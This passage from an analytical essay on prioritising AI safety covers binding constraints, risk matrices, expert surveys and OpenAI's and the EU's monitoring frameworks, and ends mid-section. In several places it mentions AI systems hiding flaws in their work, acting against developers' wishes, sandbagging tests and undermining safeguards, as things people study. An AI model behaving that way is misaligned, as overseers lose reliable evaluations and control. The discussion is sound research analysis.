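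Funding has grown, and Coefficient Giving expects its AI spending to almost triple in 2026. This fits the view that money no longer limits the field. It is weaker evidence of a talent shortage, because a funder that can place that much more money in a year has presumably found people to use it. Money left unspent because funders couldn't find anyone good enough to fund would be better evidence.

About 150 of the roughly 400 people who attended ML4Good, a training programme founded by CeSIA's head, now work in the field, though some might have found such jobs anyway. Applications to safety training programmes have also multiplied, but there are few jobs for people who want to carry out policy instead of studying it. If jobs are the scarce input, training more recruits would add to the number waiting for work, while an experienced manager who could employ ten of them would reduce it.

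Salaries could help show whether managers are scarce and beginners are plentiful. If so, employers should be raising managers' pay faster than beginners' pay. The comparison would have to allow for competition from AI companies, which can push up engineers' salaries even where another engineer would do little for safety.

A shortage may also come from how people choose jobs. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving argues that many people about to join research organisations would do more good by founding or joining organisations that build up the field. If she is right, some of the missing managers already work in AI safety, and persuading them to move would help.

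### Institutional capacity

AI companies hope to overcome the shortage of researchers by having AI systems do alignment research. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, challenges a strong version of this plan, in which alignment research is limited by how capable the AI is and so will speed up as AI becomes more dangerous. Some forecasters therefore expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

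According to the paper, structural barriers are the main bottleneck, and useful automated research depends on building institutional capacity, which is roughly the ability of organisations to direct research, check it and act on the results. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 alignment proposals a week and a laboratory's staff can properly check 20. Doubling the systems' speed would add another 1,000 proposals a week, but the staff could still check only 20.

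In their roadmap notes, Greenblatt and his colleague describe a similar limit. They expect that beyond a certain level of capability, laboratories would have to hold back smarter AI systems that do research until people understood the work well enough to know it was correct. Kokotajlo thinks alignment will take a long time, partly because checking the work is especially hard if an AI is deliberately hiding its flaws.

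However, tests can replace much of the human checking where a problem can be measured. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested automated researchers on ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. The paper warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that the methods might damage abilities it did not measure. The case for institutional capacity as the bottleneck is therefore strongest where no good test exists. A position paper can make that case plausible, but measuring the benefit of better organisation would require comparing laboratories.

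### Applying the four tests

The table puts each claim through the four tests that the Millennium Challenge Corporation uses for a binding constraint.

| Test | Political will | Talent | Institutional capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High price | No market price | Needs data on pay by seniority | Needs data on the cost of checking research |
| Response | Partly passes | Doubtful for beginners, unknown for managers | Unknown |
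| Attempts to get round it | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Success of those who need it least | Passes weakly | Passes weakly | Passes weakly |

The best evidence that increasing a scarce input has an effect concerns political will. Anthropic's Mythos model drew governments' attention to AI-assisted hacking. CeSIA's head thinks it may have done more for political awareness of cyber risk than every civil-society organisation combined, and an American executive order followed. But the order nearly failed, and it didn't address biological weapons or loss of control. This suggests that policy responds to political will, at least for one risk. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of advocacy, because the awareness came from a new model.

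A Canadian campaign is a better test of advocacy. One employee of the campaign group ControlAI brought together members of parliament from several parties, and parliamentary hearings on the risks of superintelligence followed. That is impressive for one person, although hearings are still far from enforcement.

People are trying to get round all three shortages, so such efforts can't show which shortage limits AI safety work most. Plan C is a way to make AI safer without an international agreement. Automated researchers could replace scarce human ones, and Kokotajlo's plan for checking them includes having independently trained AI systems monitor one another.

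The evidence for the last test is ambiguous. Research, which needs little help from politicians, employs more people than advocacy, but the post also attributes this to status and funders' preferences. Fellowships seem to have grown more easily than organisations that need experienced leaders, though a fellowship is also cheaper to start. Automated research has succeeded on problems that a benchmark can score, which would be expected if checking were the bottleneck, but also if AI weren't intelligent enough for harder problems.

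The claim that political will is the scarce input has the most evidence, but much of it comes from one experienced advocate. The claim about talent is more convincing when it refers to managers and founders rather than people in general. The claim about institutional capacity is the hardest to judge because the most important data would come from inside laboratories.

### Why informed people name different constraints

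Some of the disagreement comes from people having different outcomes in mind. More political will could help a great deal in getting companies to adopt measures that already work. But nobody knows which measures would produce an aligned superintelligence, so even a very determined government would need more research to achieve that.

People also look at different levels, such as a single organization or a whole government. An advocacy group might have enough money for five new staff but nobody to manage them, so its limiting input is a manager. The government it is trying to persuade may be limited by political will, which the new staff would help to create. The group's director and a minister's adviser could then name different constraints and both be right. This may be why attendees at the summit could call talent the constraint while also wanting more resources for advocacy and policy.

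The time span matters too. An organisation might recruit a manager this year, but a treaty could take many years. The ICML paper is largely about a future period when AI does much of the research. CeSIA's head expects political will to become relatively scarcer then, because AI could speed up research much more than it speeds up agreement among people. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* gives a reason to doubt this, since research might not speed up much either unless institutions improve.

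People may also notice the shortage that affects their own work. Leaders of organisations spend a lot of time hiring, so they can be expected to mention talent. The head of CeSIA, a think tank that does the kind of work the post recommends funding, tells readers to discount the argument for that reason, though it is hard to know by how much.

### Inputs that partly replace one another

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, doesn't look for one scarce input. His *Paths and waystations in AI safety* describes three "security factors":

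- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop more capable AI safely.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is.
- **Capability restraint** is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

The first and last can partly replace each other. Suppose making the next generation of AI safe would take 12 months at today's pace of research, and the leading company is only three months ahead of its rivals.

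| Pace of safety research | Time available | Work done, in months at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 3 months | 3 |
| Four times as fast | 3 months | 12 |
| Today's | 12 months | 12 |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 12 |

Any of the last three rows would be enough. The company could get there through better research, more restraint or some of each, so neither input is a bottleneck in Goldratt's sense. Faster research also makes time more valuable. If research goes four times as fast, an extra month adds four months of work at today's pace. Carlsmith makes the related point that even if AI does nearly all the alignment research, it still matters how long it has.

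Risk evaluation is harder to replace. A company that wrongly believes three months of work is enough will release its model too early, even if it has a year to spare.

Restraint by one country may achieve little if another rushes ahead, but Carlsmith argues that the incentives may be better than people assume. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To complete the calculation, suppose the country values a future it leads at 100, a future its rival leads at 20, a shared future at 60, and extinction at zero. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

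| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 54 | 8 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 29 |

The country does better to match its rival, whether the rival waits or rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together. Political will in each country then depends on political will in the other to be effective, as welding and painting depended on each other in the workshop when both had the same capacity. A leader who assumes that the rival will rush has a reason to rush too, so the assumption can be self-fulfilling.

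Beliefs about the risk can change the country's best choice. If the country thought being first carried only a 40% chance of extinction, rushing while its rival waited would be worth 60, more than the 54 from waiting. It would then rush whatever its rival did. This supports the post's emphasis on what policymakers believe, because a fairly small change in their estimate of the danger could make an agreement much easier to keep.

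Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing American companies would also slow China. If he is right, American political will would be useful even before China agreed to anything.

More restraint isn't always safer. Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate power over AI among a few actors or give authoritarian governments an advantage. A badly designed slowdown could also cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. Dean Ball similarly worries that governments could lock in bad rules by acting too early. A funder who pays for more political will should therefore care what officials intend to do with it.

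Carlsmith supports a large effort on restraint, but he disagrees with people who want the field to mostly abandon technical work in its favour. He thinks learning how to make automated alignment researchers safe is especially worthwhile, even if alignment turns out to be difficult. CeSIA's head also wants research to continue, and would fund some kinds that help advocates, such as demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in AI models. CeSIA's head includes one such experiment, on AI agents that act against their developers' wishes, in every presentation to policymakers.

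## Scoring and ranking many risks

An organisation that can't find a single binding constraint, or doubts that one exists, can score each risk and compare the results. The ranking depends on the risks, but also on the questions the organisation asks about them and how it combines the answers.

### Scores with and without units

The simplest rule is to multiply the likelihood of a harm by its size. A 2% chance of losing £500 million and a 50% chance of losing £20 million each amount to an expected loss of £10 million. Under this rule, they are equally bad, even though a £500 million loss might bankrupt a company that could easily afford to lose £20 million.

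Likelihood times impact measures only the size of a problem. The formula for marginal value also includes tractability and neglectedness:

good done per extra £ = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % more funding) × (% more funding ÷ extra £)

The bracketed terms are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra pound. The table applies the formula to the earlier invented figures for cyberattacks and multi-agent failures.

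| | Cyberattacks | Multi-agent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided by solving 1% of the problem | £1 billion | £100 million |
| Share of the problem that 1% more funding solves | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| Increase in funding from an extra £1 million | 0.05% | 20% |
| Loss avoided by the extra £1 million | £1 million | £10 million |

Few experts can supply figures like these, so surveys often ask for scores out of five instead. These scores have no units to cancel, so multiplying two of them doesn't give the good done per pound.

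Marks can still give the right order if people know what each point represents. If every extra point means ten times as much, adding the marks has the same effect as multiplying the quantities they represent. A project with 5 for importance and 3 for tractability is then as good as a project with 4 for both. Someone who multiplied the marks would get 15 and 16, and would wrongly prefer the second project.

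### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high. Many industries use these grids, partly because they require very little data.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both leaks would arguably get the highest rating for frequency. Because an ounce is negligible, the first machine's leaks would be rated a medium risk overall, and the second's a high risk. But the one-ounce leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much fuel.

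Cox proved in 2008 that risk matrices in general can produce such errors. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the proof, calls the result seriously counter-intuitive. On a graph of likelihood against severity, risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve, but the cells of a matrix are rectangles. The cells' edges cut across these curves, so a risk just inside a higher-rated cell can be smaller than one in a lower-rated cell.

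Risk matrices do worst when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones. In an invented example, a likelihood above 50% counts as high, and so does a loss above £50 million. The matrix rates a risk high if both are high, medium if one is, and low if neither is.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petty fraud | 70% | £5 million | £3.5 million | Medium |
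| Data theft | 40% | £35 million | £14 million | Low |
| Factory explosion | 5% | £70 million | £3.5 million | Medium |

Data theft has four times the expected loss of either of the other two risks but gets the lowest rating. A random guess about whether data theft is worse than petty fraud would be right half the time, so the ratings do worse than chance on this comparison. AI risks may well follow this pattern, since scams happen every day, while an engineered pandemic would be rare and enormous.

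Matrices also put very different risks in the same cell. Cox found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He concluded that organisations can't allocate money effectively using the ratings alone.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) develops a consistent way to issue and evaluate warnings of events such as heavy rain. It makes a related criticism, arguing without a formal proof that multiplying certainty by severity is inconsistent with coherent use of a risk matrix. It instead scores each level of severity separately and adds up the scores.

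Matrices can still be useful. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu examined Cox's concern using data on infected blood transfusions, and they say that a matrix can promote discussion and help distinguish high risks from low ones. Ranking 24 AI risks or dividing a budget among them is more demanding.

### How the rule decides the order

Suppose a panel gives marks out of five to two research projects. Secure hardware gets 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and safety testing gets 3 for each.

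| Rule | Secure hardware | Safety testing | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the marks | 5 | 9 | Safety testing |
| Add the marks | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| Weight importance 70% and tractability 30% | 3.8 | 3.0 | Secure hardware |

The members of the panel could agree on every mark and still disagree about which project to fund.

Renumbering the scale can change the ranking even if the panel's judgments stay the same. Suppose safety testing had received 2 for both importance and tractability. Multiplying the marks would put secure hardware, with 5 and 1, ahead by 5 to 4. If the panel had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, secure hardware would have 4 and 0, safety testing would have 1 and 1, and safety testing would win by 1 to 0.

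Multiplying the marks makes sense if the lowest mark for tractability means that money would achieve almost nothing, because adding them would let high importance make up for this. But if the lowest mark only means that progress would be slow, multiplying may penalise the project too heavily. A panel should therefore decide what the marks mean before it chooses whether to multiply or add them.

### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

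Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess the 24 risk areas in MIT's repository. The experts gave their first answers in September 2025. In October and November, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the reasons people had given, and could revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

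The experts assessed the severity only of risks they said they knew about. The number of qualified experts ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause within five years. The table shows two of the ten kinds of harm on the scale. The others include loss of privacy and loss of democracy.

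| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

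The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments add no new protections against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk area | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% confidence interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
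|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Power concentration | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The highest and lowest of these scores differ by only 0.05 points, and all five confidence intervals include a 17.5% chance of catastrophe. A different group of experts assessed each risk, so a small gap could mean that one group was more pessimistic in general. The study therefore gives little reason to rank any of these five risks above the others on severity.

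### What an average can hide

The average severity treats the five levels as equally far apart, though the harm grows far more between some levels than others. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 50 people, and another has a 50% chance of doing negligible harm and a 50% chance of killing two million. Both have an average severity of 3, but their expected death tolls are 50 and one million.

The chance of catastrophe is therefore more useful, because it distinguishes false information from dangerous capabilities much more clearly than the average scores do. But it still groups a financial loss of $100 billion with human extinction, since both count as catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither the severe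 nor the catastrophic category.

This makes it hard to use the study to test whether one risk dominates. An expert might think that misaligned AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone and that data centres have a 15% chance of causing $100 billion of environmental damage. The expert would give both the same chance of catastrophe, even though the first outcome is far worse.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that at least one catastrophe is likely. They didn't ask the experts about the combined probability, and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

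### What the mitigation figures mean

With pragmatic mitigations, the experts still gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Five remained above 10%. Three of these appear in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

The estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, nine for cyberattacks and weapons, and eight for misalignment. These reductions are not a reliable measure of tractability because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, high estimates have more room to fall and work on some mitigations may already be under way.

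Larger risks have more room to fall, and measuring each reduction as a proportion of the original risk partly corrects for this. On this measure, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by 39% to 47% for dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, power concentration and misalignment, so most of the difference between these four disappears. For competitive dynamics it fell by about 58%. This could mean the experts think races between developers are unusually easy to reduce. However, the survey described the mitigations in a single sentence, so different experts may have imagined different policies. Someone who pictured a treaty between the United States and China would expect a larger reduction than someone who pictured a voluntary code of conduct.

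### How far the experts agreed

In a separate question, all the experts were asked to choose up to three of the 24 risks that worried them most. No risk was a top concern for more than 26.8% of them.

| Risk area | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 26.8% |
| Power concentration | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 22.1% |
| Loss of shared reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

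Even the most popular choice got only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if everyone had picked three at random. This is good evidence that AI experts don't agree on a dominant risk, but much weaker evidence that no risk dominates, because each expert might be convinced that one does but disagree with the others about which.

The top concerns also differ from the severity scores. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but 20th for severity. Experts could choose risks outside their own fields only in the question about top concerns, and they may have been less well informed about those risks. They may also care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well.

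A ranking for the whole world may not suit one organisation. The study also scored 14 sectors of the economy on their vulnerability to each risk. Health care scored 4 out of 5 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance, none of which was among the five most severe risks overall. A hospital that copied the overall ranking might spend too little on preventing staff from trusting a wrong diagnosis.

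The people who suffer from a risk may not be best able to reduce it. The experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. A consumer group and a developer could therefore accept the same severity scores and still need different plans.

### How much weight the Delphi figures deserve

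The experts knew about AI risks but had no established record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme events than good general forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other specialists. Most of the experts were men, and 79% came from Europe or North America. AI welfare scored low because the scale didn't cover harm to AI systems, so Saeri and colleagues leave those scores out of the main charts.

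The results are hard to compare with other forecasts. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but at least one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million. Saeri and colleagues say that their results are broadly within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, which would allow a figure of 20% where forecasters would give 2%.

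MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, says that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established risk-management frameworks. Even if the experts overestimated the danger tenfold, a 1% chance of a million deaths would still mean an expected loss of 10,000 lives. The study therefore gives good reason to take many AI risks seriously, although its exact ranking of them is unreliable.

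### What $10 million could achieve

While the Delphi study asked which risks were worst, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked which technical research would do most to reduce severe harm from AI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published the results. The researchers invited 515 specialists, of whom 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. The survey covered 105 research areas, and specialists assessed only those they knew about.

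They said how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 to 5:

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average scores to get its "promise". They didn't ask about neglectedness, but their tractability question partly covers it because it was about what a fixed amount of extra money would achieve. The survey therefore comes closer to measuring marginal value than a list of the most severe risks does.

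However, the scores measure how strongly people agree, rather than how much harm the research would prevent. A specialist might give two areas 5 for importance because they strongly agree that one would reduce the risk of accidents that kill 200 people and that the other would reduce the risk of extinction.

The highest-scoring area was forecasting which new abilities AI models will gain as they grow. It scored 5 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, giving a product of 21.25. Tests of whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons ranked second, with 20.22, and tests for deception and related behaviour ranked third, with 20.19. Six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities.

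The exact order is fragile because so few people assessed each area. Only three rated the importance of forecasting new abilities. If one of them had given it 4 instead of 5, it would have dropped to third place, and a 3 would have dropped it to sixth.

Research into hidden capabilities, including models that deliberately do badly in tests, has better support. Its 16 raters gave it average scores of 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, and they disagreed less than the raters of any other area. The 12 raters of verifiable AI architectures, which are designs that researchers can mathematically check for safety, disagreed the most. The averages of 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability make this area look like a moderately good investment, but some specialists probably thought it was excellent and others thought it was nearly worthless.

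O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because fewer than three people had rated their importance or tractability. These included everything under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. One of the missing areas was research on methods to limit power concentration. A funder who saw only the ranking could easily mistake its absence for a judgment about its value.

### Important but hard to improve

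The survey also identified eight areas that seemed very important but difficult to improve with $10 million over two years. The table gives their average scores out of 5.

| Research area | Aim | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Restrict who and what can reach a model's inner workings | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Supply-chain integrity | Check that nobody has tampered with hardware or software | 4.57 | 3.00 |
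| Understanding model reasoning | Learn how language models reason and where they fail | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing self-copying | Stop a model sending itself to outside computers | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Weight security | Encrypt and protect the numbers that make up a model | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing | Keep a model secret and unaltered while it runs | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting tampering | Find altered models and corrupted training data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
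| Eliciting latent knowledge | Find out what a model knows but doesn't report | 4.25 | 3.25 |

The survey's table has a ninth area, a method of using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones. The summary describes the group as security engineering and research into how models work, and probably omits this method because it is neither.

"Not tractable" is a strong description of some of these scores. Understanding model reasoning, for example, scored 3.50, halfway between neutral and agreement. It also ranked 12th overall, so it is among both the 15 most promising areas and those that are hard to improve.

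A low tractability score here reflects only what $10 million could achieve over two years. O'Brien and colleagues think the low-scoring areas probably need larger, multi-year programmes, and suggest that governments are well placed to pay for them. A philanthropist with $10 million and a government with $1 billion could therefore reasonably fund different things based on the same survey.

The choice of rule also affects these areas more than the leaders. With a 70/30 weighting in favour of importance, access control would rise from 44th to 18th of the 76 ranked areas, and understanding model reasoning would rise from 12th to fourth. Forecasting new abilities would stay in first place. As far as the rule is concerned, a funder can therefore be somewhat more confident in the top of the list than in the position of security research.

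IAPS's *Expert Survey*, a short summary of the results, recommends that funders with less than $10 million support dangerous-capability tests, oversight tools and work on systems of many AI agents. Of the 53 specialists, 52 named at least one area as both important and tractable. This suggests that money could do some good, but the specialists chose which areas to assess, so it isn't surprising that they thought well of at least one. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people favoured their own research.

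### What AI safety leaders would fund next

Attendees of the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security broadly agreed that talent was the field's main shortage. A survey before the summit asked them more directly about marginal spending. They rated whether people working on existential risks should put more or less into each area "on the current margin", from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), and 59 people allowed the organisers to publish their answers.

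The area with the most support was AI-enabled human takeover, meaning the use of AI to establish something like a permanent authoritarian state. Its average score was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more work on it. Improving the long-term future scored +0.51, and misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14.

This negative score is compatible with worry about misalignment. The attendees' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Someone could think misaligned AI is the largest risk and still prefer to give the next pound to another problem because misalignment already receives much more money. One attendee said bioterrorism should get less from this community because national security agencies would probably deal with it. The attendee wanted more attention on the risk of an authoritarian state because the same agencies might help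 create one.

Respondents' priorities also differed by how soon they expected powerful AI. They estimated when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2033. Those who said 2032 or earlier leaned towards putting more into work on misaligned takeover, while those who gave a later date leaned substantially towards putting in less. This makes sense if people who expect such AI soon think there is little time left to solve alignment. The average of −0.14 could therefore become positive if more people came to expect powerful AI sooner.

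Attendees could also choose up to three kinds of work that they thought should get significantly more resources. The four most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. These results fit the claim that political will is scarce, but some of the attendees also make that claim, so the results add little independent evidence.

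### Objections to the summit survey

Soon after the organisers published the results, a critic argued that they had invited people partly because they already shared a particular set of views. The organisers' recommended reading also included several memos favouring more work on AI-enabled human takeover. The critic estimated that the attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and compared the process to an echo chamber.

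The organisers replied that they soon began ordering the memos by attendees' votes, and that memos about risks from aligned AI were popular. They also thought many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda. These points reasonably answer the objection about the reading list, but they don't address the selection of attendees, who could have agreed with one another before they arrived.

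Another critic named five schools of thought that the invitations might have underrepresented, including supporters of a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of these were decently represented. The critic also doubted that everyone at such a large event was a leader, so the average might combine the views of influential thinkers with those of people who had thought about the question much less.

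The wording of the question causes a more basic problem. "More" could mean taking money from another area or growing the whole field. Suppose half the respondents assume a fixed total budget and vote +1 for human takeover and −1 for misaligned takeover. The other half assume the budget will grow and vote +1 for both. The averages are then +1 and 0. A reader might conclude that the group thinks spending on misaligned takeover is about right, when half want to cut it and half want to increase it.

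The slight lean against misaligned takeover is therefore weak evidence. Support for work on human takeover is stronger, since nearly three-quarters of respondents wanted more of it and it got the highest score. This also agrees with the Delphi study, in which power concentration was the second most common top concern. But the two surveys used different definitions. The Delphi category included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is a much broader problem than a permanent dictatorship.

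### From a ranking to a budget

None of these surveys gives a funder enough information to divide a budget. The Delphi study has the best evidence on severity, but it didn't cover the cost of mitigations. Its experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and from competitive dynamics by about ten percentage points each. If the measures for one cost $2 billion and those for the other cost $20 billion, the cheaper set would do ten times as much good per dollar, but the severity scores would be the same.

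Respondents to the IAPS survey judged whether a specified amount of money would produce significant progress, not how much risk that progress would remove. The summit survey covered changes at the margin without specifying an amount, so its answers show which direction respondents would like to move in, but a funder can't use a score of +0.78 to decide whether to add $5 million or $500 million.

A more useful survey could ask experts how much an extra $10 million of research over two years would reduce the chance of a million deaths. Their answers would all be in percentage points, so a funder could compare research on pandemics with research on misalignment. The answers would vary widely. If one expert said 0.001 percentage points and another said 0.1, the funder would see that they disagreed by a factor of 100, whereas both might choose "agree" on a five-point scale.

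Until such figures exist, a ranking is most useful for deciding which risks to investigate further. A funder could take the ten highest-scoring risks, look for specific projects that address them, and estimate what each would achieve. It should also look for inexpensive projects lower on the list. Saeri and colleagues note that a moderate risk may be very easy to fix, and a funder who investigated only the most severe risks would miss it.

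## What organisations monitor and how warnings are combined

A ranking of AI risks can go out of date within months, because a new model may be far better at hacking or biology than the one before it. Developers therefore also monitor their models. They choose indicators, set a threshold for each, and decide in advance what to do when a model reaches it. They also need a way to combine the readings, since a model may be close to one threshold and far from the others.

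### How OpenAI chooses what to track

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets thresholds for three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk must meet all five of these conditions to join the list:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe how advanced AI would lead to the harm. |
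| Measurable | Tests of a model's abilities closely track the potential for harm. |
| Severe | Thousands of people could die or suffer grave injury, or the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. |
| Net new | Without advanced AI, nobody could cause the harm in this way, on this scale or at this cost. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to prevent or repair it. |

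Risks can fail these conditions for very different reasons. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped testing how persuasive its models were. It had evidently found some way to measure persuasion, since recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI explained that persuasion doesn't fit a framework for severe harms, and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, could cause severe harm, but much of the knowledge needed to build one is secret, so OpenAI can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

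OpenAI now lists nuclear and radiological weapons as one of five research categories, which are risks it studies but does not yet track. The others are long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without direction), self-replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test).

Some research categories change how OpenAI treats the tracked categories. For example, if a model seems to be sandbagging, OpenAI can replace the model's test score with a cautious estimate of its capabilities. The company can therefore use a measure of sandbagging to judge how far to trust its other indicators, and averaging the measure with them would lose that information.

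### Two levels of warning

Each tracked category has two thresholds, which the table gives in shortened form.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help. |
| Cyberattacks | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws by itself. | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. |
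| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer. | The model fully automates AI research, for example by achieving a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. |

A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do harm inside the company. When OpenAI published the framework, it had not yet worked out what safeguards would be adequate for Critical, and it promised to halt further development of any model that reached that level until it had.

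Automated tests give the first sign that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and has the best available tools, but still treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, then reviews the results. It can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a long test by outside experts, before making a recommendation to the company's leaders.

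The score therefore only informs the group's judgment. This lets the group discount a badly designed test, but could also let it explain away a bad result. OpenAI partly guards against that by leaning towards caution. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, explains that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

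### The European list

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Four "specified systemic risks" are on every signatory's list automatically:

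- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other risks. They begin with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include damage to privacy, the environment and democratic processes, and concentration of power.

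Suppose a company is considering whether its chatbot might damage public mental health. It would collect incident reports, published research and information about similar models. It would then check whether the risk has three essential features: it comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models, it would significantly affect the EU market, and its effects could spread widely through products that other companies build on the model. Other features, such as harm that is fast or hard to reverse, would strengthen the case for calling the risk systemic. If the company decided that it was, it would have to write scenarios for the risk, estimate its probability and severity, and set criteria for accepting it.

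This process can add risks the drafters never thought of. Its weakness is that the company decides whether its own product poses another systemic risk, and each one it finds creates more work for the company.

### One company with two lists

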